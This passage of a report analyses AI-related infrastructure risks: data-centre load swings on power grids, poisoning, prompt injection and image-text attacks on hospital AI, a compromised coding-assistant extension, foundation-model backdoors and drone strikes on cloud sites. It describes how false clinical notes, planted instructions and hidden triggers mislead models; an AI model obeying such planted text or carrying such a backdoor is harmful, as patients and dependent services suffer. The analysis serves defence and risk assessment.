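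The method delays jobs least when the attack is deliberate, because synchronised jobs already share a rhythm and each needs only one short delay. With a hundred such jobs, the typical power swing fell from 30.7 to 4.6 megawatts. An attacker could respond by making the timing irregular, but that would also make the jobs harder to keep in step. When the rhythm varied by 10%, the method still removed 40–50% of the oscillation's energy.

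### Attacks through ordinary requests

Someone could raise a data centre's power use without renting computing capacity there, by sending an AI service computation-heavy requests such as sponge examples. *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, in its mildest example, 53.5% more computing work raises the site's average power by 21.4%, assuming that only 40% of the site's power use depends on the work. The example also relies on the highest amplification that an earlier study had found for one kind of request. If the chips are already busy, the extra requests queue, which prolongs the high demand without raising its peak.

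Yu and colleagues simulated a microgrid with solar panels, a battery and a data centre. In the main test, they assumed changes in load of up to 15%. These changes alone never made the microgrid unstable, and neither did changes of 5–10% to the control settings of the solar inverter, the device that connects the panels to the network. Together, the two could make small oscillations grow instead of dying away.

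The attacker therefore needs much more than an account with the AI service. Yu and colleagues also assume access to the inverter's settings, live electrical measurements and records of past operation. An attacker with that access has already broken into the power system by a route that involves no AI, and the requests to the AI service only add the final disturbance.

Whether an attack could succeed also depended on its timing. Over five simulated days, an attack could succeed under at least one of the sampled combinations of sunshine and demand in 4,726 of 7,200 minutes. It could succeed under at least 90% of them, weighted by likelihood, in only 41 minutes. The simulated data centre drew between 20 and 25 kilowatts, so a site thousands of times larger may not behave the same way.

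### When data centres leave the grid

On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Many line faults clear by themselves, so automatic equipment switched the line back on several times. This fault was permanent, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected from the grid.

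The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, investigated the cause. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that many of the data centres counted voltage dips. Three within a minute typically made a site switch to backup power and stay there until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that the load came from about 60 separate connections, which lost between 2 and 85 megawatts each. The sites reacted together because they had similar protection settings and experienced the same dips, without anyone coordinating them.

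Power companies have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station. A sudden loss of demand has the opposite effect, raising both frequency and voltage. In 2024 the frequency reached 60.047 hertz instead of 60, and the voltage peaked at 7% above nominal. Operators could correct both without much trouble.

It happened again on 17 February 2025. PJM, which coordinates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, puts the loss at about 1,500 megawatts, while NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, put it at 1,800, as reported in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

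The largest event came on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled loose from its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused overheating. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), presented with engineers from the local power company, Dominion, gives the preliminary findings. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect. PJM gives the total as about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum, perhaps because some load had already come back. The frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, against the 30 the rules allow, and reported no significant effect on reliability.

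The second wave is the most worrying, because a large enough first loss can cause the next one. The line's protection worked correctly each time, and Emanuel Bernabeu of PJM said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid". These events also make the renting attack look roundabout, because one loose conductor moved more load than the whole simulated site in the Saudi-like network, and an attacker who damaged a line would not need access to any AI system.

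### What the regulator has required

NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted these losses. In September 2025 it sent grid companies a list of recommended practices, and their replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. This was the third such alert in NERC's 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

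The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions that grid companies should take, including finding out how each data centre reacts to disturbances, simulating the loss of many at once, testing new sites and installing recorders. They had to report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise a company for failing to take the actions themselves. Data centres did not have to do anything, because NERC's standards did not yet cover them.

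Mandatory rules are on the way. On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered NERC to file standards by the end of the year. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (FERC, 2026), also requires a plan for a second phase by March 2027. NERC (2026) drafted three new standards, which cover data for connecting and modelling a site, communication with grid operators, and protection and disturbance recording. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that they passed their final ballot in October. NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

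The standards would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. An earlier draft set the minimum at 20 megawatts. In the 2024 event, the average loss per connection was about 25 megawatts, so some of those sites may be too small for the standards to cover, although a site can have several connections.

The first phase also leaves out the most direct remedy, a rule on the depth and duration of voltage dips that a data centre must tolerate before disconnecting. Wharton expects that rule in 2027. Slow power swings are harder to regulate. The May alert tells grid companies to ask how quickly a site's demand can change and whether the site trains AI, but if the site rents out its computers, the answer depends on its customers, who may change from week to week.

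## How could an attack on AI disrupt health care?

An attack on a hospital's AI could harm patients by making it give wrong advice that staff follow, or by shutting it down, which would slow care. Researchers have mostly studied wrong advice, using simulations. The evidence from real hospitals comes from attacks on ordinary computer systems.

### What AI does in a hospital

US hospitals have adopted AI quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. They estimate that 81% used some kind of AI and 77% used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier.

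| Use of AI | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Writing notes from a recording of the consultation | 73% |
| Predicting which inpatients will get worse | 70% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% |
| Supporting clinical decisions | 54% |
| Scheduling | 53% |
| Writing messages to patients | 42% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Writing discharge summaries | 34% |
| Answering patients through a chatbot | 32% |

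These figures count hospitals, so they do not show how heavily each one uses its tools.

Many of the tools read patient records. At a European university hospital, 1,028 staff used a language-model assistant inside the record system over five months, mainly to find information and get help with documentation (Yuksel, 2025, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*). In September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare gained a connection to records in Epic, the leading US record system, according to *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026).

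Agents are at an earlier stage. In *AI agents in clinical practice*, Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) found them mostly in administrative work. According to *Agentic AI in Dermatology*, agents at Ochsner Health, a US hospital group, continuously look through the patient lists of primary care staff. In October 2026, Epic was exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*).

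A person is supposed to review most clinical output. Doctors sign their notes, radiologists write the final report, and clinicians check AI-drafted replies to patients, as Garewal (2026) notes in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*. But chatbots usually answer patients directly, and scheduling software can move an appointment without a clinician checking the change.

The clearest case of treatment without prior review comes from online medicine in Utah. An agent made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctors check the renewals for the first 250 patients before a pharmacy receives them. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, doctors check those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, although a pharmacist can refer a doubtful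 renewal to a doctor. The agent can only renew what a licensed provider has already prescribed, so someone who misled it could keep a patient on a drug that they should have stopped taking, but could not start them on a new one.

In May 2026 the state was considering whether to require the agent to see the patient's existing health record, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The record would help the agent notice that a drug had become unsafe, but it would also give an attacker more text through which to influence the agent.

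### Poisoned medical text

Language models are trained on medical text that developers collect partly from the web, where anyone can publish. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that a small amount of false text can make a model worse. They replaced 0.001% of a common training dataset with misinformation about vaccines and trained a model on the result. The false text amounted to about 2,000 articles, or one million of the dataset's 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The model produced 4.8% more harmful content, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

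That increase is modest, but the usual medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, which is more worrying because a hospital that chose a model by its test scores would have had no warning.

The attacker needs no access to the hospital or the model. NYU Langone, the team's hospital group, explains that someone could publish false articles when developers' programs are known to collect web pages, and hide the text from human readers. But the attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the text, fail to filter it out, train a model on it and sell that model to the targeted hospital. Poisoning is therefore a poor way to disrupt care in a particular city in a particular week, although poisoning a general-purpose model could affect many customers at once.

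An attacker with access to the finished model can be more precise. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, published in 2024, shows that changing 1.1% of a model's internal numbers can plant a chosen false fact while the model still does well on other medical tasks. The attacker would need access to the supplier's systems or a way to replace the model file the hospital downloads.

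Neither experiment shows that today's commercial models are poisoned, or how well their developers' filters work. Alber and colleagues also proposed a defence that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

### False notes in the patient's record

Prompt injection works much faster, because the attacker only has to change what the model reads while it is in use. A medical assistant may read notes copied from other systems, reference documents and the output of other companies' software. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) placed instructions in the fields that describe a patient's visit and in the data attached to X-rays.

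*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) describes the best experiment on this. The researchers took 591 questions from US medical licensing exams and added a passage to the end of each patient description, arguing for a wrong answer chosen at random. Depending on the AI system, 22–61% of previously correct answers changed to the wrong answer the passage argued for. In one case, the system first recommended a drug to protect a newborn exposed to HIV. Given a false note citing expert consensus, it recommended only reassurance.

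Some of the systems used a team of AI agents that discussed each case and were meant to correct each other. This gave little reliable protection because every agent read the same false note, which makes this another common-cause failure. In one team, most agents agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two thirds with one.

Existing defences were good at stopping notes that gave the model an explicit instruction. But even against the best of them, the note citing expert consensus succeeded in 31% of cases with one model and 44% with the other. That note contains no instruction for a filter to find and looks like something a doctor might write.

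The models could often recognise the false notes when they looked at them separately. Sakib and colleagues asked each model that had followed a note whether the patient's findings supported it, and the model rejected it 84–89% of the time. They built a defence on this result:

1. A language model separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
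2. If any judgment in the record favours the system's decision, a model checks every judgment against the findings alone.
3. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system decides again.

The defence cut the attacks' success rate to 4–7% and hardly changed accuracy on normal cases. In a harder test, the systems wrote free-text advice after reading poisoned reference documents. With the defence, 12–20% of the answers were harmful, compared with 27–33% without it.

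Sakib and colleagues report that the defence also withstands attackers who know about it. But the defence relies on the findings being true. Someone who could alter a laboratory result would corrupt the evidence the checker uses, much as the attacker in Xia's grid experiment corrupted the solar readings.

The harmful documents in that harder test came from *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a set of 9,697 medical test cases. Its tests of 13 open models showed that a defence can reduce the number of harmful answers without reducing severely harmful ones as much. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier which attacks still get through, as well as how many.

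### Do current models still fail?

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest success rate. The study simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, and inserted hidden text, such as invented research findings, into some of them. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 attacked conversations and 4 of 108 normal ones. An October 2025 test used larger models and a single scenario, in which the attacker tries to make the model recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five.

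Fifteen attempts at one scenario are weak evidence of how often such attacks would work in general. The attacker in this test had also planted malicious code in the patient's browser, where it changed messages before they reached the model. That code could probably also change the reply on the screen without manipulating the model.

A much larger test found lower success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead general-purpose agents through material the agents read. To succeed, an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

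Even a 0.5% success rate matters if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent and nobody noticed the failures, 100 attempts would give a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). A model trained to ignore planted instructions may still rely on a false clinical opinion, because the opinion contains no instruction.

Medical agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also failed in tests. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that harmful instructions generally worked better when the user typed them than when the agent read them in notes or tool output. This is somewhat reassuring for a hospital whose staff are the only users. All these models have newer versions that may resist attacks better, but these results don't suggest that the problem has gone away.

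### Hidden text and altered scans

Models that interpret images also read any text in them, including text too faint for people to notice. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025) tested 594 attacks that exploited this on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found all four susceptible. The attacker has to get an altered image to the model but needs no access to its inner workings.

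Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, added misleading text to 100 clips of surgical video. When the text stayed on screen for the whole clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. Text shown only briefly lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy less, to 71–73%. On ten clips that showed bleeding, labelling them as free of bleeding cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%.

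To carry out this attack, someone has to intercept the video between the surgical camera and the model, for example by compromising the connection to a cloud service. In most operations, the surgeon is watching the same video and can see the blood. The attack would be more dangerous if the AI were counting sponges or looking for a small polyp that the doctor might also miss.

Altering the medical content of a scan can deceive people as well as AI. Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, trained a model to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them, and showed the results to three radiologists. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in about 99% of the scans with an added tumour, and judged about 94% of the scans with a removed tumour to be healthy. After they learned about the tampering, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with an added tumour and 87% of those with a removed one. An AI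 screening tool misdiagnosed all of the altered scans.

The attacker needs access to the hospital's internal network or to the system that stores the scans. With permission, Mirsky's team intercepted scans inside a real hospital, which did not encrypt them on its own network. The screening tool is now old, but a newer one would not necessarily do better, because it may have only the altered scan to analyze. A digital signature added by the scanner would reveal the change regardless of which model read the scan. The attack affects one patient at a time, so it is better suited to harming a particular person than to overloading a hospital.

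Adversarial examples are less of a threat here because they fool only the model. A radiologist who looks at the scan before seeing the AI's output has a good chance of reading the scan correctly.

### Would a clinician notice?

A doctor who checks the AI's advice may be the last safeguard against an attack, but automation bias makes that check less reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the clearest experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

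| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping the readers. The readers also knew that they were in a study, and a wrong rating on a mammogram does not always change what happens to the patient. Still, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong.

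Language models seem to have a similar effect. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases. Doctors who received correct AI advice throughout scored about 85% on average, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73%. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output critically, so a short warning to staff probably won't be enough to prevent such mistakes.

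Wrong AI advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were much less accurate with incorrect AI advice than without it. People defer to AI more when its answers are hard to check. Having the AI explain its answer does not reliably help, because the explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

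Experience only partly protects people from misleading AI suggestions, and the doctors who gain most from AI are often the least experienced. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that gain.

Ordinary mistakes by AI would also help to hide an attack. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which only 33 of 100 emergency discharge summaries written by GPT-4 were free of errors. Newer models are better, but a doctor who finds an odd sentence in an AI-written summary will probably correct it without suspecting an attacker.

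These experiments leave out much of what happens on a ward. A patient who doesn't improve gets another examination, more test results arrive, and a nurse or pharmacist may question the dose. Human review will catch some attacks, particularly crude ones and those against patients who stay long enough for staff to reassess them. It is much less likely to catch a plausible error in a quick decision, such as whether to send someone home from the emergency department.

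### When a hospital loses its computers

Loss of service is easier to notice and has been documented for longer. On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis with ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays. Synnovis tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. They could not match patients' blood as quickly as usual, so they used more type O blood, which is safe for most people, and the national blood service appealed for donors.

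In 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. A long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

Deaths also rise when ransomware hits the hospital itself. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared US hospitals before and during such attacks, using records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Hospitals treated 17–25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. The paper estimates that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The full number is presumably higher, since the study leaves out people with other insurance.

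An attack on one hospital can also affect others. In 2021, a ransomware attack disrupted a hospital group in San Diego for about a month. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff et al., 2023) examined two nearby emergency departments and found that their emergency alerts for suspected strokes rose from 59 in the four weeks before the attack to 102 in the four weeks after it began.

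These incidents show what happens when hospitals lose records, laboratory results and communications. None of them were attacks on AI, so they are relevant to AI only to the extent that losing it would have similar effects.

### Losing an AI tool and losing the records

For most of the uses in the survey, the effects would be much smaller. This is a rough comparison for a typical hospital today:

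| Task | If the AI fails | If the records system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes | Doctors type them | Staff write on paper and enter the notes later |
| Spotting patients who are getting worse | Nurses rely on their own measurements and simpler warning scores | Nurses do the same, without earlier results to compare |
| Reading scans | Radiologists work without assistance, perhaps more slowly | Radiologists may lack earlier scans and the patient's history |
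| Prescribing | Conventional software still checks for allergies | Staff have to ask patients what they take and are allergic to |
| Appointments | Staff book them by hand | Staff may not know who is coming |

According to Richwine and colleagues, 66% of US hospitals have AI built into their record systems, so a hospital that loses its records usually loses much of its AI too. Losing only the AI normally leaves the records intact. An attacker who wants to close a hospital therefore has little reason to target its AI, because ordinary ransomware does more damage.

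This could change if hospitals cut staff because AI is doing the work. A hospital with half as many radiologists could not go back to reading every scan without AI, and doctors who have used an AI assistant for years may be slower without it. The adoption figures do not measure how much hospitals have cut staff or how much slower doctors have become without AI.

AI agents that can change records are the more immediate concern. If someone misled such an agent into altering doses in hundreds of records, staff might not notice for days. The hospital would then have to work out which entries were false, and might have to take the whole system offline to do it. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* noted in June 2026 that people still supervise most clinical agents closely, so few hospitals are likely to be that exposed yet. An attacker could do the same damage without AI by using a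 stolen staff password, but might need only a letter sent from outside the hospital to mislead an agent.

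## Can one compromised AI supplier affect many services at once?

One compromised supplier can affect many services at once if they share something that an attacker can corrupt or switch off and have no substitute ready. When an attack disables one hospital's computers, neighbouring hospitals can usually take some of its patients, but if the attack disables a shared supplier, the neighbours may have lost their systems too.

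Suppose 100 hospitals in a region each lose an AI service on 1% of days. If they use 100 unrelated suppliers, about one hospital loses the service on a typical day, and the chance that ten or more lose it on the same day is less than one in a million. If they all use one supplier whose failures affect every customer, all 100 lose the service on one day in 100, and none lose it on the other days. The average number of hospitals affected per day is the same, but sharing one supplier is much worse for the region and much more useful to an attacker.

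### What the services share

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that investment in AI is concentrated in a handful of private companies while the technology spreads into energy, transport and communications. A few developers also supply the foundation models on which other firms build their products, and ARI adds that these developers' training data overlap substantially. NIST calls this an "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting one crop everywhere.

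| What customers share | How a fault reaches many of them | What can contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud data centre | Everything running there slows or stops | Working copies somewhere else |
| AI model | Every product built on the model may have the same weakness | Checks that do not use the model |
| Software library (ready-made code that programmers include in their own products) | Every product with the faulty version has the flaw | Testing before installation |
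| Coding assistant | It runs harmful instructions on programmers' computers, or puts flawed code into many products | Limited permissions and code review |

Customers often can't tell which suppliers they have in common. A hospital might buy a note-writing tool from one company, which rents a language model from a second, which runs the model in a third company's data centre. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, most governments don't know in detail which critical services depend on which cloud facilities.

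Coding assistants can affect even organisations that have decided not to use AI, because the programmers who write their ordinary software may use it. In a 2025 survey that ARI cites, 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily. The security company Aikido found that 20% of the organisations it surveyed had suffered serious vulnerabilities from AI-generated code. Aikido sells products that look for such flaws, so it has some incentive to report a high figure.

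Customers that share a model may fail in different ways, because the damage also depends on what each customer lets the model do.

### The altered coding assistant

The July 2025 attack on Amazon Q Developer is the clearest example of how widely a single change can spread. The product was an extension that adds an AI assistant to a code editor. Once the malicious instructions were in the official version, a widely used marketplace distributed them, so the attacker did not have to break into any customer's computer. Customers who followed the usual advice to download software only from the official source were not protected.

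Amazon's release process had missed the instructions by the time the syntax error stopped them, so the attacker's carelessness saved the customers.

The product had 964,000 installations, but not all of them would have received the altered version, because some users would not have updated. If working instructions had run on one installation in a thousand, a rate invented for illustration, they would have run on about 960 computers. Many of these would have belonged to programmers, who often keep passwords and access keys for the systems they maintain.

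To cause a power cut, an attacker would still have needed one of those programmers to have access to a utility's live systems, or would have had to get harmful code through testing and into a product that the utility then installed. Slow updating makes the second route harder, although it normally makes operational technology less secure. A plant that installs new software twice a year will probably hear about a bad release before installing it.

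### A backdoor in a shared model

Poisoning a foundation model could affect even more customers. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) argues that a backdoor in a foundation model would spread "simultaneously" to every system built on it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, like the white square in the earlier example.

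The hidden behaviour might well spread that way, but simultaneous harm requires more:

- The backdoor has to survive any further training that the makers of each product do.
- The trigger has to reach each product's input at about the right time.
- Each product needs enough authority to do damage, and nothing independent may stop it.

A backdoor might therefore be present in a thousand products but cause serious harm in only three. The article gives no example of a poisoned foundation model disrupting a real defence or infrastructure system, so the scenario it describes is better read as hypothetical.

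Finding a backdoor beforehand is difficult, and the experiment with poisoned medical text suggests that ordinary test scores may not help find one. Buying from two developers helps against attacks that exploit weaknesses particular to one model. In the simulated nuclear control room, for example, no recorded attack succeeded against all four models. Using two developers helps less against backdoors if both trained their models on the same poisoned web pages.

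### Commercial AI in the US armed forces

The US armed forces now buy AI from some of the same companies as civilian services. The most important military system is probably the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, which helps commanders find and track targets. In 2026, Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, an established programme with its own place in the budget. According to ARI, the aim was eventual "enterprise-wide integration" of Maven into command and control systems. The decision commits the forces to Maven, but some units may not depend on it yet.

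ARI cites reports by *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* that US forces also used a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude, in the campaign against Iran and in the raid that captured Venezuela's president. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations among the reported uses in Iran. AI's role in the Venezuela raid remains classified. These accounts don't show how much worse the operations would have gone without Claude, so they aren't enough to judge the effect of losing it.

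The Pentagon's leaders want to adopt AI faster. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Among civilian agencies, the Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications, and Customs and Border Protection uses it to analyse border crossings. In a 2024 survey by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week.

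Military and civilian reliance on the same suppliers is easiest to see in cloud computing. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts Maven, according to RUSI, and runs Claude for some US intelligence functions, according to Kahn. AWS also serves banks, universities and government departments. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, and all four sell cloud services to civilian customers.

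Kahn's conclusion that the boundary between commercial cloud computing and military operations "has largely vanished" is fair for the suppliers but overstated for the buildings and networks. In DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*, the Air Force contractor Sean Gorman says that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States. "Sensitive" here means Impact Levels 4 and 5, two of the Pentagon's categories for how strongly a cloud must protect its data. Gorman adds that data centres abroad could still hold contractors' data and non-operational data.

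This separation should protect classified work from an outage at a commercial site, but it gives less protection against a flaw in the model itself. If a classified network runs a copy of a commercial model, any backdoor in the model comes with it. To activate it, the attacker would still have to get the trigger into a network closed to outsiders, perhaps through a document or image that the military collects and feeds to the model.

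### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by AWS, Amazon's shared cloud computing service. Another drone came down near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, in a statement quoted in *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026). One strike started a fire, and the authorities cut the power to two clusters of data centres, according to The Express Tribune's *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'* (2026). Amazon expected recovery to take at least a day.

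EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* names the ride-hailing service Careem and the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay among those reporting outages on Tuesday 3 March. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and Emirates NBD had disruptions through Wednesday. The business news site EnterpriseAM also lost its website, and got it back by moving to another AWS location and restoring missing data by hand from its own computers. By then Careem, Alaan and Hubpay were working again, but Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact centre were still down.

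Cloud companies design their services to keep running if a building is lost. AWS divides its data centres into regions, and each region into at least three availability zones, which are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of each other. If three zones each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, all three would fail on the same day about once in a billion days. In a war the failures are not independent, because an attacker who can reach one zone can usually reach the others. The Bahrain damage affected several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

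Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* covers a further reported strike in April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies in the region. In July the Guards said they had hit the Bahrain site again with cruise missiles. This had no apparent effect on services because Amazon had moved its customers elsewhere long before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.

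On 15 September, Amazon said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, but was still trying to restore resources at the other two UAE sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes Amazon's statement that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions from backups or from data that remained accessible. The outage could be over in days for a company with a copy elsewhere, but some of the loss was permanent for companies without one.

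*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes the disruption as regional and global, while Chan called it "localized and limited" and contrasted it with earlier AWS software faults that had caused outages around the world. The named failures fit Chan's description better. They also suggest that a bad software update can cause wider disruption than a drone strike, because the same software runs in every region.

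No military effect is documented. AWS didn't directly answer DefenseScoop's question about US military work at the three sites, and the Pentagon didn't immediately respond. Iran's Fars news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to identify its role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities, which suggests Iran wasn't sure what was there. RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did any military work for the United States or Israel. They suggest Iran also wanted to frighten investors and disrupt daily life.

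TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Has Iran Exposed Everything?* (2026) nevertheless states that the strikes "demonstrably impacted" Israeli targeting systems, but it gives no measured delay, cancelled mission or official account to support this. It infers the effect from the Israeli armed forces' use of Amazon's cloud, which doesn't establish which data centres they used or whether the work moved elsewhere.

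The strikes are also limited evidence about AI. They mostly disrupted banking, payments, deliveries and business software, which would have failed even without language models. However, a hospital or army that reaches its model through one cloud region can lose access to it for the same reason a bank loses its app.

### AI needs power, and power companies need AI

Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI helps to manage power and communications networks, and that AI data centres depend on both.

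ARI's analysts warn that a successful attack on one of the specialised substations or large transformers that supply AI data centres could put a site out of action for months. Most of these sites have backup power only for short interruptions. Even when data centres are far apart, much of their traffic passes through a few exchange points. Fibre cables often run along the same routes as power lines and roads, so a single storm or attack can cut several of them. If the cable between a hospital and a data centre is cut, the hospital can't use the data centre even if its generators are working.

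Damaged cables can also prevent cloud providers from moving work elsewhere, which is their main remedy for an outage. Gorman told DefenseScoop that international fibre routes to the Gulf had not diversified as quickly as data centres had grown. According to Kahn, 17 submarine cables pass through the Red Sea, which was under threat during the war.

Each failure can prolong the other. If a blackout shuts down a data centre that runs an AI service the power company uses to plan repairs, the repairs take longer and the data centre stays shut for longer. Grid engineers already face a similar problem because many power stations need outside electricity to start, so they keep some stations that can start on their own. A utility that uses a cloud model to plan its recovery also needs a backup, such as a plan that works on a local computer or on paper.

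The loop seems weak at present. Most AI in power companies forecasts demand or warns technicians about equipment, and conventional protective relays work without it. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions in data centres could cause cascading failures in other critical systems. The Gulf strikes partly tested this, and neither Kahn nor RUSI mentions a power cut or a closed hospital among the consequences. But Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. A utility with experienced planners can manage without the model for a week, but may not be able to once it has let them go.

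### Would more suppliers be safer?

A large supplier can afford security specialists, constant monitoring and spare data centres, which a small hospital cannot. If a drone hit a hospital's only server room, the hospital would have no other site to move its systems to. RUSI's analysts point out that Ukraine expanded its digital public services under Russian bombardment, which supports the case for a cloud that can move work abroad.

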